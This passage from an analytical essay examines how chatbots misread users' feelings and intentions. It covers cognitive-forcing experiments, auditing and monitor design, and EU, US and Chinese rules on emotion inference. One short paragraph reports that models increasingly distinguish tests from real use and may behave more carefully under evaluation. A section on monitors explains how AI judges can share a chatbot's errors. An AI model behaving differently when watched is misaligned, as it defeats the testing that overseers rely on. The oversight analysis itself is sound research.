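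Buçinca and colleagues also report that people tended to give lower ratings to the designs that protected them best, though the average differences were small. People found the forcing designs more complex but did not trust or like them significantly less. On the full task, which included choosing a good substitute, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking to correct the AI's mistakes but had no significant effect on the rest. Both groups got better at picking the ingredient to remove.

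The questions an interface asks people to consider seem to affect how much they over-rely on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Some first answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to mental effort. Doing both brought no extra benefit. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between these designs by asking users which they preferred would have picked the less protective one.

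Other attempts have failed. Requiring written responses in the watchdog experiment had no detectable benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing did not reduce bias when people made decisions about mental health emergencies with the help of a biased AI. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, reports that some studies found cognitive forcing made people defer to machines more, and mentions physicians who grew tired of alerts.

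These differences may arise from whether the person has anything to check the advice against. In the meal task, the overlooked ingredient was in the photograph. Bias in an AI's judgments of psychiatric patients may show only across many cases, so thinking harder about one patient wouldn't expose it. If this is right, forcing should help the traveller, who knows how she feels, more than the user whose brother sent a curt text. Forcing could still help that user if the interface asked her what the chatbot's reading assumed, because she might realise that nothing in his message showed he was trying to make her feel guilty.

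### Three answers about the supervisor

The employee who asked about her cold supervisor could get at least three kinds of answer. The first is one confident reading, such as "He's under pressure from above." This is interpretive closure, and it gives her no way to find out whether the reading is true.

The second kind gives several readings and explains how to tell them apart: "He may be unhappy with your work, he may be stressed, or you may be noticing ordinary behaviour because you're anxious. Is he like this with your colleagues too? If so, stress is more likely." *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists falsifiability among the properties an AI needs to deserve trust. For claims about minds, this could mean saying what evidence would count against each reading.

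Some arithmetic shows why the choice of evidence matters. Suppose the probabilities start at 40% that he is displeased with her, 35% that he is stressed and 25% that nothing is wrong. A stressed supervisor would be cold to her colleagues 80% of the time, a displeased one 20% and an ordinary one 10%. Multiplying and rescaling, as with the traveller's three moods, gives these results:

| | Displeased with her | Stressed | Nothing wrong |
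|---|---|---|---|
| Before she looks | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| He is cold to colleagues too | 21% | 73% | 6% |
| He is not cold to them | 52% | 11% | 37% |

She would learn much more from either result than from waiting to see whether he is still cold next week, since he could be cold then whether he was stressed or displeased. Without such a test, a list of interpretations gives her no way to choose between them.

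The third kind of answer is a question, such as "What did he do in those meetings that he doesn't usually do?" She may realise that he only looked at his phone, or remember that he cut her off twice. Either way, the chatbot gets evidence it didn't have, and she has started to judge for herself. But if she has already told it everything she knows, another question only delays the answer.

No experiment on reading other people seems to have compared these three kinds of answer. The best choice probably depends on who has the missing evidence. A question is suitable when the user knows relevant facts but hasn't mentioned them. Several readings, with a test to choose between them, are suitable when the user could find out the facts. A single reading is right when the evidence points one way, as with the partner who tracked someone's location and restricted her friendships.

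### The case for Socratic design

The philosopher Philipp Koralus defends a version of the third answer in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025). He starts from a dilemma: modern life presents more choices than people can handle, but both refusing and accepting help from AI carry risks. People who refuse it may lose agency, the ability to act effectively, while those who accept it may lose autonomy and end up with what he calls "autocomplete for life", because the priorities that guide their lives no longer come from them.

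Koralus wants AI to behave more like Socrates, by asking questions that open up an inquiry while keeping its complexity manageable. He objects to using AI to steer people gently towards choices that are good for them, as some governments have done by enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out, because somebody has to decide what is good and AI could apply that decision to a whole population at once. He thinks societies find the truth partly because many people inquire separately and adapt to what they learn. If one chatbot told millions of employees that cold supervisors are usually stressed, they would all share its mistake, and few would look for evidence against it.

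A little evidence suggests that questions can improve reasoning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, in which people judged logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it stated them. The study supports Koralus only indirectly, because judgments of an argument's logic are easier to score than judgments of a supervisor's mood.

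Questions can also steer. "Have you done anything that might have annoyed him?" directs the employee towards one explanation, and "Has he been under a lot of pressure?" towards another. Neither states a claim that she could dispute. Koralus himself describes research in which people chose differently depending on whether a form asked what to accept or what to reject, though he adds that large effects of this kind are hard to find. Researchers could measure the problem by giving people the same story and varying only the question:

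steering = P(thinks he is displeased | first question) − P(thinks he is displeased | second question)

A more neutral question, such as "What did he do differently?", should leave people's beliefs closer to what the evidence supports. But a company could write Socratic questions that serve its own interests, just as it could write a misleading disclosure.

A more practical objection is that friction drives people away. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the chatbot that flattered them, and Pendse and colleagues cite evidence that extra barriers make people more likely to drop out of mental health care. Suppose a careful chatbot halves the number of bad decisions, but four in ten of its users leave for one that asks them no questions. Bad decisions across the whole group then fall by only 30%, and the users who leave may be those who most needed to slow down.

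Friction can be unfair as well as unpopular. Koralus notes that forcing employees to answer a question about their pension before they can continue is partly coercive, and the same is true of a chatbot that withholds its opinion until users have written their own. Someone who asks for a direct answer may already have thought about the problem all day.

Designers could reduce both problems by adding friction only when a mistake would do serious harm. The chatbot could discuss the supervisor freely, but ask the employee what she is assuming before it drafts her resignation. It could offer its own view whenever she wanted it, labelled as a guess. This compromise would miss some harm, since a mistaken belief can do damage without leading to any single dramatic action. For example, she might slowly become guarded with a supervisor who was only tired.

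### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI has made a public commitment that bears on these choices in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Another of the five, faithfulness to human intent, is the foundation for the rest, and OpenAI treats a user's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what she values.

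These two values can conflict. If the employee writes "Don't give me a list, just tell me what he thinks of me", following her instruction seems to require one answer, while respecting her agency might require several. A reply could do both by saying briefly that nobody could tell from two meetings and naming the one thing most worth finding out. Honesty, also one of the five values, rules out inventing a confident answer in any case.

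The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it isn't evidence that they behave that way. There appears to be no published test of whether ChatGPT has become better at leaving such questions open since October. Researchers could send it ambiguous situations like those Yuan and colleagues wrote, with and without a demand for a direct answer, and count how often it offers more than one explanation and a way to choose between them. They would also need to follow real users to see how many went on to find out which explanation was right.

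## Checks by developers, independent monitors and regulators

The employee with the cold supervisor may eventually learn whether the chatbot was right about him, but not whether it gives thousands of other employees the same confident answer, or how many of them resigned because of it. Developers, independent monitors and regulators could find this out by comparing many conversations, asking people afterwards what they meant, and tracking what happened to them.

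Checking many cases helps most when errors are uncommon. If a chatbot misreads people 5% of the time, a user who checks 20 of its readings has a 36% chance of finding no mistakes (0.95²⁰). An auditor who checks 2,000 will usually estimate the error rate to within one percentage point.

Outsiders can also run experiments. An auditor could send a chatbot the same ambiguous message twice, changing only the writer's sex, and see whether the interpretation changes. A travel company could give half its customers, chosen at random, a version of its chatbot that asks before it books. If those customers cancel fewer flights than the rest, asking probably prevented some misreadings. A single traveller can't make this comparison because they use only one version.

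### Whether a system gives the same answer twice

The easiest check is to give a system the same evidence several times and see whether its reading changes. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, borrowed this test from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. They divided 15 calls to a contact centre into 552 segments. Three models (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each used the recordings and transcripts to score every segment four times on a long list of measures, such as how agitated or engaged the caller was. If a score changed between runs, the caller couldn't have caused the change, because the recording was identical.

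The researchers summarised each measure with an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC for a single run = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

ICC for the average of k runs = (B − W) / B

B reflects how much the scores differ between segments, W reflects how much they differ when the model scores the same segment again, and k is the number of runs. If, for example, B is 10, W is 1 and k is 4, the ICC is 0.69 for a single run and 0.90 for the average of four. Krzemińska and colleagues call 0.9 or more "excellent" and anything under 0.5 "poor". A measure can therefore look excellent in a report that averages several runs but be too unstable to guide a live reply, which usually depends on one run.

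Gemini 2.5 Flash was excellent on 126 of 213 measures in a single run, GPT-4o on 88 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 46. Only 31 measures (15%) were excellent on all three. Gemini 2.5 Flash was least consistent about emotions, where it was excellent on just 4 of more than 60 measures and its average ICC was 0.45. On measures of how efficiently the conversation was going, it was excellent on all 14. (The paper's tables disagree about GPT-4o's record on emotions, giving it 8 excellent measures in one place and 24 in another.)

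These figures also limit how accurate a score can be. In the standard model of measurement error, a score's correlation with the truth can't exceed the square root of its reliability:

correlation with the truth ≤ √ICC

An ICC of 0.45 limits the correlation to at most 0.67. An ICC of 1 removes that limit, but the score can still be wrong. Krzemińska and colleagues compared models in pairs. Of the 31 measures with excellent reliability on every model, only 9 produced nearly the same values in every comparison, and 5 produced unacceptably different values in every comparison. When two models each score the same caller consistently but give different scores, at least one of them is consistently wrong.

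Models can agree with one another and still be wrong. Suppose several chatbots treat every message containing "fine" as consent and every message with an exclamation mark as anger. They would pass a reliability test perfectly and agree with one another, but they would all book the flight that the tired traveller didn't want.

Krzemińska and colleagues chose not to measure accuracy, arguing that people are not a stable standard where interpretation is involved. That is a fair warning about self-reports, but without some evidence from the callers, nobody can tell whether a model's consistent readings are correct. The study was also small, and stronger models may be more consistent, but newer models don't improve on every measure. Average reliability on measures used to personalise a service fell from 0.98 in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.85 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a developer would need to repeat the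 test after each update.

### An audit that asks people what they meant

To find out whether readings are right, an auditor has to ask the people concerned. A feasible audit could work like this:

1. Invite a random sample of users and tell them what the auditor will read. Add extra conversations in which a mistake would be serious, such as those where the chatbot spent money or drafted a resignation.
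2. Soon after the chosen message, ask the user privately what she meant and how sure she is. Allow "several things at once" and "I don't know" as answers. Only then show her the chatbot's interpretation.
3. Record what the chatbot said about her and what it did next.
4. Compare its readings with her answers, separately for different groups of users and different stakes.
5. Contact the same people a few weeks later and ask what followed.

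The order in the second step matters because a machine's label can change what people think they feel, as the skin-sensor experiment found. The third step catches systems that name a mental state correctly but then act as though they hadn't (the explicit-to-applied gap). For an auditor, what the chatbot did is safer evidence of its inference than its written reasoning, which can be an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer.

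An overall error rate can hide a higher rate for a minority of users. If a chatbot misreads 5% of messages from native speakers and 20% of those from other users, and four fifths of its users are native speakers, its overall error rate is 8%. To compare groups, auditors may need sensitive facts such as ethnicity or health. A July 2026 law amending the EU's AI Act has made it easier to use such data. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), only providers of high-risk systems could previously use it to detect and correct bias. Providers and users of other AI systems now can too, if it is strictly necessary.

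The greatest weakness of this design is that people can refuse to take part. Suppose 30% of those invited agree and 6% of them report a misreading. The true rate among everyone invited would be 1.8% if none of the refusers had been misread, and 71.8% if all of them had been. Neither extreme is plausible, but people whom a chatbot has hurt may be less willing than others to discuss it. An auditor could check whether the refusers cancelled more bookings or stopped using the service sooner than those who took part.

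Taking part may also change how people write. Krzemińska and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Eiband and colleagues in which users who expected a system to analyse them adjusted how they communicated. An auditor could avoid this by asking permission to review past conversations, though people would then remember less clearly what they had meant.

Auditing what a chatbot says about absent people is harder. If an auditor called the brother to ask what he meant by "Fine, do what you want", the brother would learn that his sister had discussed him with a chatbot. The auditor could instead recruit pairs of relatives or colleagues who both agree beforehand, but people in a bitter quarrel are unlikely to volunteer together.

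These checks are slower than testing a model with invented messages before release, but those tests are becoming less trustworthy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. A chatbot that handles ambiguity carefully in a test may be less careful with real customers.

### What a monitor's alarms are worth

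An audit samples conversations afterwards, while a monitor reads all of them as they happen and flags any that look wrong. Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages contain a serious misreading by the chatbot, and the monitor catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misreading | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No serious misreading | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
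| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags (14%) are correct. The monitor is fairly accurate, but harmless messages are so much more common than real misreadings that the small share it flags by mistake outnumbers the real misreadings.

Whether 14% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, she needs about 36 minutes to find each serious misreading. If she picked messages at random, she would need more than eight hours. The same monitor would be a poor choice for interrupting users, because six of every seven interruptions would be mistaken.

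Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more misreadings. If the monitor caught 95% of misreadings, 16% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 80% but cut its false alarms from 5% to 1%, 45% of its flags would be right. But a developer can't know any of these rates without establishing which messages the chatbot misread. The developer therefore needs to check the monitor against an audit that uses self-reports. Otherwise, the 80% may only measure how often the monitor agrees with another machine.

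### Independence and shared errors

A company could ask a second AI to check the 575 flags. If the second AI has the same error rates as the monitor but makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm 64 of the 80 real misreadings and about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so 72% of the confirmed flags will be right. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the monitor, it will confirm all 575 flags, including every false alarm.

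Real systems probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and a judge that sees only the conversation lacks the same facts as the chatbot. Human reviewers can share mistaken impressions too, as the readers in Bagdon and colleagues' study did. An auditor could measure the problem using conversations for which users have said what they meant:

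shared error = P(judge is wrong | chatbot was wrong) − P(judge is wrong | chatbot was right)

A result near zero would suggest that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's. A large positive result would mean that the judge fails mostly on the cases the chatbot gets wrong, which are the ones the company needs it to catch. Choosing a judge from another developer may help, but the company should test whether it does.

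Human organisations can also lack independence. A developer has the best access and can act on what it finds, as Anthropic did with sycophancy in relationship advice. But Anthropic also chose what to measure, and a test for flattery can miss false certainty. An outside auditor paid by the developer may hesitate to publish a result for fear of losing the next contract.

An auditor is in a stronger position if it draws its own sample, sees the operator's instructions to the chatbot and can publish without the company's permission. It needs the instructions to tell a mistake from an attempt to sell expensive tickets. Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to allow this access. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices.

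### Reading intimate conversations

Someone has to read the 575 flagged messages. The chatbot made no serious mistake in 495 of them, so these false alarms take up reviewers' time and may let a stranger learn about a user's marriage, illness or debts. Some messages also expose other people, such as a user's brother, who have not agreed to the review.

Sampling considerably reduces the intrusion on privacy. An auditor can estimate how often a chatbot misreads people from a couple of thousand conversations, used with consent and deleted afterward. Continuous monitoring protects individuals better but requires a system to examine everyone's conversations. Companies can have software read the conversations first and show human reviewers only totals, as Sharma and colleagues largely did with 1.5 million Claude conversations. Nobody then reads most of the messages, although the software may misinterpret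 them. Removing names gives limited protection, because a detailed account of a family quarrel can identify the family.

People may also confide less if they know someone might read what they write. A lonely user might stop mentioning what worries her most, which would make the chatbot more likely to misread her. It seems reasonable to monitor continuously only for dangers that can't wait for an audit, such as suicide, and to measure everyday misreadings with users' consent.

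### The law in the European Union

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that materially distort people's decisions through "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies to companies that sell such systems and organisations that use them. National authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

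This rule doesn't depend on people noticing manipulation, and it covers subliminal techniques, which they may be unable to notice. But an overpriced ticket probably isn't significant harm, so the rule probably wouldn't cover it. A related ban on exploiting vulnerable people covers vulnerability due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances, so it doesn't protect a traveller who is merely tired. Neither ban is aimed at a chatbot's honest mistakes about what someone thinks or feels.

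Article 5 also prohibits AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person in the areas of workplace and education institutions" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*), except for medical or safety reasons. This ban too binds both sellers and users. The law firm Freshfields says it is mainly meant to prevent discrimination and intrusion where one side has power over the other. An employee may know that the software has misread her but be unable to argue with her manager, so the rule does not rely on her spotting the error.

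Agent Scout (2026) reports that, in the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis, the Act's ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data but not from text. The ban would stop an employer from using software to detect resentment in an employee's voice, but not in her emails. The Act also treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover software that detects tired workers.

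Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, depends on people spotting errors. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment systems and most permitted forms of biometric emotion recognition. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits and override their output. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

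Suppose a system reads an applicant's written answers and reports that she lacks motivation. A recruiter who understands automation bias still doesn't know what the applicant meant. The experiments on warnings give little reason to think that awareness alone would lead him to reject a wrong reading. He needs a reason to doubt it, and the simplest way to get one is to ask her what she meant. Article 14 gives him the power to overrule the system but doesn't require him to ask her.

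These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and biometrics, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys will start on 2 August 2028. Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor how their products perform after release, a duty the amendments kept, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes. An ordinary companion chatbot that reads only text is not on the high-risk list, so neither duty would normally cover it.

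### State laws in the United States

Besides requiring notices and reminders, state laws on companion chatbots mostly address suicide. *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are we still rational people?"), a Fudan University report by 辛, 沈 and colleagues (2026), describes the strong public controversy that followed suicides among young American users.

New York requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer those users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's Senate Bill 243 requires operators to have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. As enacted in 2025, it also requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many referrals they have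 made. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Both states make the operator responsible for recognising the danger, so a user in crisis doesn't have to notice that the chatbot has misunderstood her. California's right to sue, however, depends on an injured person or her family discovering what went wrong. The number of referrals is also a poor measure of accuracy, because it may include jokes mistaken for crises and leaves out people in real danger whom the operator missed.

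### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules go furthest in making companies responsible for users' emotional states. Five government bodies issued the rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that they exclude services without such interaction, including customer service and work assistants, so a Chinese travel company's customer service chatbot could misread a tired customer without breaking these rules.

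Article 8 of the rules translated in full in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) forbids providers from catering to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. This comes close to prohibiting harmful sycophancy. The article also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Article 10 requires providers to monitor their services and promptly find and correct systematic errors. It doesn't define systematic errors, but regularly mistaking exhaustion for anger could plausibly count as one.

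Article 13 requires providers to recognise when users are in danger. If a user shows extreme mood swings, the chatbot must respond with calming content and encourage her to seek help. If she clearly shows that her life is at risk, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must step in and contact her guardian or emergency contact. A false alarm can do more harm here than in California or New York, because the man who typed "Kill me now!!" about his workload could ignore a hotline number but would have to explain himself if the provider called his mother.

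Providers must assess a service's safety before launch and again once it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how they identify people in extreme states and how they handle complaints, but the rules set no minimum accuracy for identifying either extreme or everyday emotions. Provincial authorities review the assessment reports each year and can inspect providers that haven't done one. App stores must check that the assessment exists before listing an app. Most of the evidence still comes from the company being assessed. An independent auditor would generally need users' explicit consent to see their conversations, because Article 16 restricts sharing them with third parties. Latham & Watkins put the highest fine at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, which is small for a large company. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

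| Rule | Who is responsible | Does it rely on people spotting errors? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Sellers and users of the system | No |
| EU ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Sellers and users of the system | No |
| EU human oversight, from December 2027 | Providers and the organisations using the system | Yes, on trained overseers |
| New York and California, suicide and self-harm | Operators of companion chatbots | No, except for lawsuits in California |
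| China, human-like AI | Providers, and app stores for some checks | Mostly no, though complaints help |

China's rules make providers, rather than users, responsible for watching for problems. This is an improvement where users are least able to protect themselves, but it relies on the provider's system to judge users' states of mind correctly. The American requirements to detect suicidal thoughts rely on the same ability for a narrower task.

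### Whether to ban some inferences

The EU forbids employers to make inferences of a kind that China requires companion services to make. Both rules have some merit. The argument for a ban is strongest where the person can't refuse. Suppose an employer's software analyzes an employee's calls and reports that she resents her manager. If she objects, the manager may take that as more evidence of resentment. Greater accuracy wouldn't help her either, because a correct reading would tell him what she had chosen to keep to herself.

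A ban may also be easier to enforce than an accuracy standard. An inspector can find out whether a company uses emotion-detecting software without reading the employee's conversations or deciding whether she was really resentful. The emotion scores in the call-centre study were not very repeatable, which is another reason not to let them influence anyone's pay, though that reason would no longer apply if the scores became more repeatable.

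One argument against banning emotion inference is that nobody can hold a conversation without inferring what the other person means. If a chatbot offers to book a flight and the user replies "Fine, do what you want", the chatbot has to interpret the reply before it can decide whether to book. A language model may also represent a user's anger in its internal activity without naming it, so a developer might respond to a ban by only stopping the chatbot from mentioning emotions. Users would then find its mistakes harder to see and correct. A broad ban would also prevent a system from noticing that someone was in danger, which is why the EU allows exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

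A ban can also depend on an arbitrary boundary. An employee's resentment is equally private whether software detects it in her voice or in her emails, yet the EU treats the two differently. Some people also want machines to detect their feelings. An adult who asks a companion chatbot to tell her when she sounds low is in a very different position from an employee whose manager is listening.

These objections are stronger against banning inferences in general than against banning particular uses of them. A law could forbid companies from using a customer's inferred mood to set prices or time offers, whether they inferred it from her face, voice or typing. The chatbot could still infer that the traveller was tired and suggest she decide tomorrow, but it couldn't choose that moment to try to sell her the most expensive ticket.

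An auditor could check compliance without knowing what the chatbot had inferred. It would pose as many customers who wanted the same journey, write some of their messages to sound tired and others alert, and compare the offers:

exploitation = P(pushes the expensive fare | sounds tired) − P(pushes the expensive fare | sounds alert)

A large difference would not prove intent, because the company could say that tired customers want fewer options. But a regulator would be entitled to ask why the one option left was the most expensive.
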